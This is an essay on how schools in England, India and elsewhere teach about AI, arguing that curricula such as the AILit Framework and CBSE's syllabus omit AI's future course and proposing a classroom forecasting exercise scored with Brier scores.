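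Schools are changing too slowly to teach most of Gen Z about AI. Teachers in England will begin teaching the revised national curriculum in September 2028, according to the National Centre for Computing Education. That curriculum ends at 16, so the only members of Gen Z to follow it will be those born in the last four months of 2012, for one year. India's new curriculum is for children of about 8 to 14, nearly all born too late to belong to Gen Z. China's education ministry aims to make AI teaching "basically universal" in schools by 2030, according to CSET's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools*. Most people now in their late teens and twenties would have to learn about AI from universities, employers and one another.

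### Should anyone teach forecasts that experts dispute?

A teacher who presents one forecast as settled could harm students. Some medical students may have avoided radiology because Geoffrey Hinton said AI would replace radiologists. The LEAP experts' dates for AGI span several decades, so a school that based its careers advice on AGI arriving around 2030 would ignore most of that range.

Teachers can instead present the disagreement, for example by assigning both the *AI 2027* scenario and "AI as Normal Technology". But students will not learn how likely either view is just from reading two opposing texts, so they also need some way to test both views against events.

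Schools rely on forecasts even when their lessons do not discuss the future. A careers adviser who recommends a five-year route into accountancy is assuming something about what accountancy will be like in 2031. The adviser never states this assumption, so the pupil has no opportunity to question it.

### Despair

Bleak forecasts could also make young people miserable without giving them anything to do. dvd's students already expected AI to take the jobs they wanted, and a data science student who replied to the account described similar desperation among classmates. Hirabayashi and colleagues recommend support groups at Harvard, and want the university to prepare for mental health crises brought on by automation, loss of meaning or fear of catastrophe.

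On jobs, though, expert forecasts are less bleak than many of these students believe. LEAP's median expert expects white-collar employment in the United States to grow slowly until 2030. An accurate lesson might reassure a student who expects to be unable to earn a living. A lesson on extinction could worry students, since many think the risk is close to zero and the median AI researcher in 2023 put it at 5%.

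What students can do with the information depends partly on their age. A 19-year-old can change courses, vote or ask an employer how it trains its juniors, while a 12-year-old can do none of these and may have to live with the worry for years. Hirabayashi and colleagues suggest giving university students practical help, such as careers advice that takes automation into account and talks by graduates whose jobs AI has already changed. With younger pupils, teachers could keep to questions about the next few months, which are less frightening and whose answers the class can check together.

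### Officials first?

If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, people who are now over 50 will make most of the important decisions, so spending effort on teenagers may seem misguided. A 20-hour course for all American teenagers of a single age, about four million people, would take about 80 million hours of their time, compared with 10,700 hours for all 535 members of Congress.

The comparison matters a great deal to a charity that can pay for either a schools programme or briefings in Washington, but much less to a school, where a lesson on AI replaces another lesson rather than a briefing for senators. Briefing officials may also achieve less than one would expect from the numbers, since a prompt about AI's long-term effects had no clear effect on local US officials' expectations. Politicians also respond to voters, who elected 102 new members of the House in November 2026.

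For the next few years, the objection is a good reason for organisations that can reach officials to focus on them. It is weaker for later dates, because some of the officials of 2045 are now at school.

### Ignorance or a different judgement

People who worry about AI escaping human control often treat young people's focus on jobs, inequality and the environment as a sign that they misunderstand the danger. One reader of dvd's account feared that students' misconceptions would make it harder to save their lives. Another thought the students had raised concrete problems that people working on AI safety underrate. A third pointed out that nearly all the students' concerns would remain even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

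The Harvard survey offers some evidence that concern about jobs is not always due to ignorance of larger risks. Hirabayashi and colleagues asked students to describe their biggest concerns about generative AI and sorted the answers by hand:

| Biggest concern | Answers |
|---|---|
| Job loss | 44 |
| Overreliance | 17 |
| Misinformation | 16 |
| Misuse | 13 |
| Inequality | 11 |
| Extinction | 9 |
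| Bias | 3 |
| Other | 21 |

Only 9 of these 134 answers were about extinction, but about 40% of all the students surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Unless the students who wrote answers were very different from the rest, many of them took the risk seriously and still put something else first. A student might do so because job loss is more likely or will come sooner, or because she has some idea what to do about it.

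Other disagreements are about facts. Many of dvd's students dismissed the risk of losing control of AI because they thought it could not have goals. Some also seemed to assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is right and act on it. Experiments on how models behave can provide evidence for or against these beliefs, so an instructor who challenges them isn't telling students what to value. The students also laughed at the idea of an AI utopia. One said that even if AI cured every disease, "they're not giving you those drugs". Someone can make that prediction about who will benefit and still expect a great deal from the technology.

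A teacher can separate disagreements about likelihood from disagreements about priorities by asking students how likely a catastrophe is before asking them to rank their concerns. A student who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and still ranks unemployment first has made a judgement about priorities. If she says the chance is almost zero, it makes sense to ask why before concluding anything about her values.

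### Who is responsible

The argument for early understanding can sound like an excuse for adults to hand a problem to the people with the least power to solve it. AI literacy programmes are open to this complaint because they focus on what pupils do. About two-thirds of the competences in the AILit Framework list "responsible" as an attitude pupils should develop. In *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a post announcing the framework, Rowe (2026) stresses that refusing to use AI can be a responsible choice. I agree, but a pupil's refusal to use a chatbot doesn't affect whether her future employer buys one.

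The framework does ask older pupils to look beyond their own behaviour. They examine how companies and institutions build AI to serve particular interests, and how business decisions affect its energy use. This knowledge can help them hold powerful people to account, but that answers only part of the objection. Teaching teenagers about AI risk does not relieve legislators of their duty to act on it, and a government that offered lessons in place of regulation would deserve the criticism.

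### What schools teach about AI's future

The OECD and the European Commission published a draft of their framework in May 2025 and the final version on 18 June 2026, after receiving comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries. The framework will also contribute to the 2029 round of PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. Its 19 competences fall into four groups:

- Engage with AI has seven, including checking AI's answers, explaining how it can amplify bias and comparing how much energy different systems use.
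- Create with AI has four, on using it to develop ideas and on originality and copyright.
- Manage AI has four, on dividing work between people and machines.
- Shape AI has four, on testing, designing and improving AI systems.

None of the 19 is about where AI may be heading. The closest the AILit Framework comes is an activity in which older pupils look at works by people, by AI and by both together, and consider how AI may change art. OECD / European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), the full text of the framework, expresses the hope in its introduction to Shape AI that pupils will come to see AI systems as "deliberate and human-driven, rather than inevitable". That message is encouraging, but pupils get no practice in working out which developments people could still prevent.

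One statement in the framework could make pupils worse at forecasting. It lists, among the facts they should know, that AI simulates critical thinking and originality but lacks them. The four works it cites for this date from 2016 to 2023. Teachers have good reason to warn children against treating a chatbot as a friend or an authority. But whether simulated originality is real is a philosophical question that employers and mathematicians don't have to settle, because they care only about the quality of the work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge credited Claude with a crucial suggestion in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A pupil who had learned that AI lacks originality would probably have thought that very unlikely.

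India's curriculum is more technical and sets out how much time to spend. CBSE allots 100 hours a year in classes 6 to 8, of which 40 are for computational thinking and 20 for AI, leaving 40 for projects. Over three years, pupils therefore spend 60 hours on AI itself:

| Class | What pupils study, with five hours for each topic |
|---|---|
| 6 | What AI is, types of data, simple patterns, online safety and ethics |
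| 7 | Methods of prediction, AI in industry, charts and data analysis, bias |
| 8 | The stages of an AI project, applications, fairness in data, privacy and misinformation |

This curriculum doesn't cover AI's future course either. CBSE hopes pupils will be able to keep pace with evolving technologies, but none of the learning outcomes requires them to consider what those technologies might become. The omission fits CBSE's message in the webinar that AI is "no longer a future to prepare for" but something to deal with today. India's education minister nevertheless presented the curriculum as a step towards "future-ready learning" (Press Information Bureau, 2026).

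Both programmes therefore teach pupils to use AI and to recognise its present harms. The AILit Framework covers more of those harms, including energy use and the treatment of artists, while CBSE teaches more of the mathematics.

Older Indian students come slightly closer to the subject. CBSE's *Artificial Intelligence Class XI*, an elective for pupils of about 16, includes a careers unit called "Unlocking your Future in AI", which assumes strong demand for AI workers and requires pupils to find ten companies that are hiring for AI jobs. In the ethics unit, they summarise "Humans Need Not Apply", a 2014 video arguing that machines could make much human labour unnecessary. The syllabus includes no exercise in working out how likely either strong demand for AI workers or mass unemployment is.

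### A lesson in making forecasts

Both programmes could include such an exercise. Pupils in the Shape AI group judge AI systems against their own criteria and against benchmark tests, and they could also predict the next result. Indian pupils in class 7 already learn to draw line graphs and to predict a number from past data. They could plot METR's time horizons, extend the line and discuss why it might bend.

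The lesson would begin with about ten questions that the class can settle by the end of the term. Each would need a date, a source and a rule for deciding the answer. Some should be about what AI can do and others about its effects on work or school, since people can be right about one and wrong about the other. The choice of questions can sway pupils, because a list of only breakthroughs suggests that breakthroughs are normal. Pupils should therefore write half the questions, and the teacher should include several where the most likely answer is that nothing much will change.

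Every pupil would write down a probability and a reason before any discussion, as dvd's students did with their answers, so that confident classmates don't sway the others. The class would then read the best arguments for fast and slow change, and pupils could revise their forecasts. At the end of term they would calculate their Brier scores. The table shows how two imaginary pupils might do on three questions.

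| | Pupil who expects a lot | Pupil who expects little |
|---|---|---|
| METR reports a longer time horizon than ever before | 95% | 70% |
| A model meets Epoch AI's standard for its employees on at least one task | 70% | 20% |
| Adverts for junior office jobs on a chosen website fall by more than 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Score if only the first happens | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Score if all three happen | 0.08 | 0.48 |

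Lower scores are better, so each pupil scores well under one outcome and badly under the other. The teacher doesn't need to hold or hide a view about AI, because the outcome determines who was closer.

The teacher should not base grades on these scores, because ten questions leave too much to luck. Suppose a pupil gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events and is perfectly calibrated. There is about a 15% chance that nine or more will happen, giving her a score of 0.13 or better, and about a 15% chance that five or fewer will happen, giving her 0.29 or worse. That is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Adding more pupils would not help, since they would all be answering the same ten questions. It would be fairer to grade pupils on their reasons, their arithmetic, and whether they changed their forecasts when they learned something relevant.

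Pupils could also answer one or two forecasting questions in LEAP's wording and seal their answers in an envelope. They might estimate what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The teacher would reveal what the experts and the public said, and how widely the experts disagreed, only after the pupils had written down their answers. A pupil who is 16 now will be about 20 when she can check hers.
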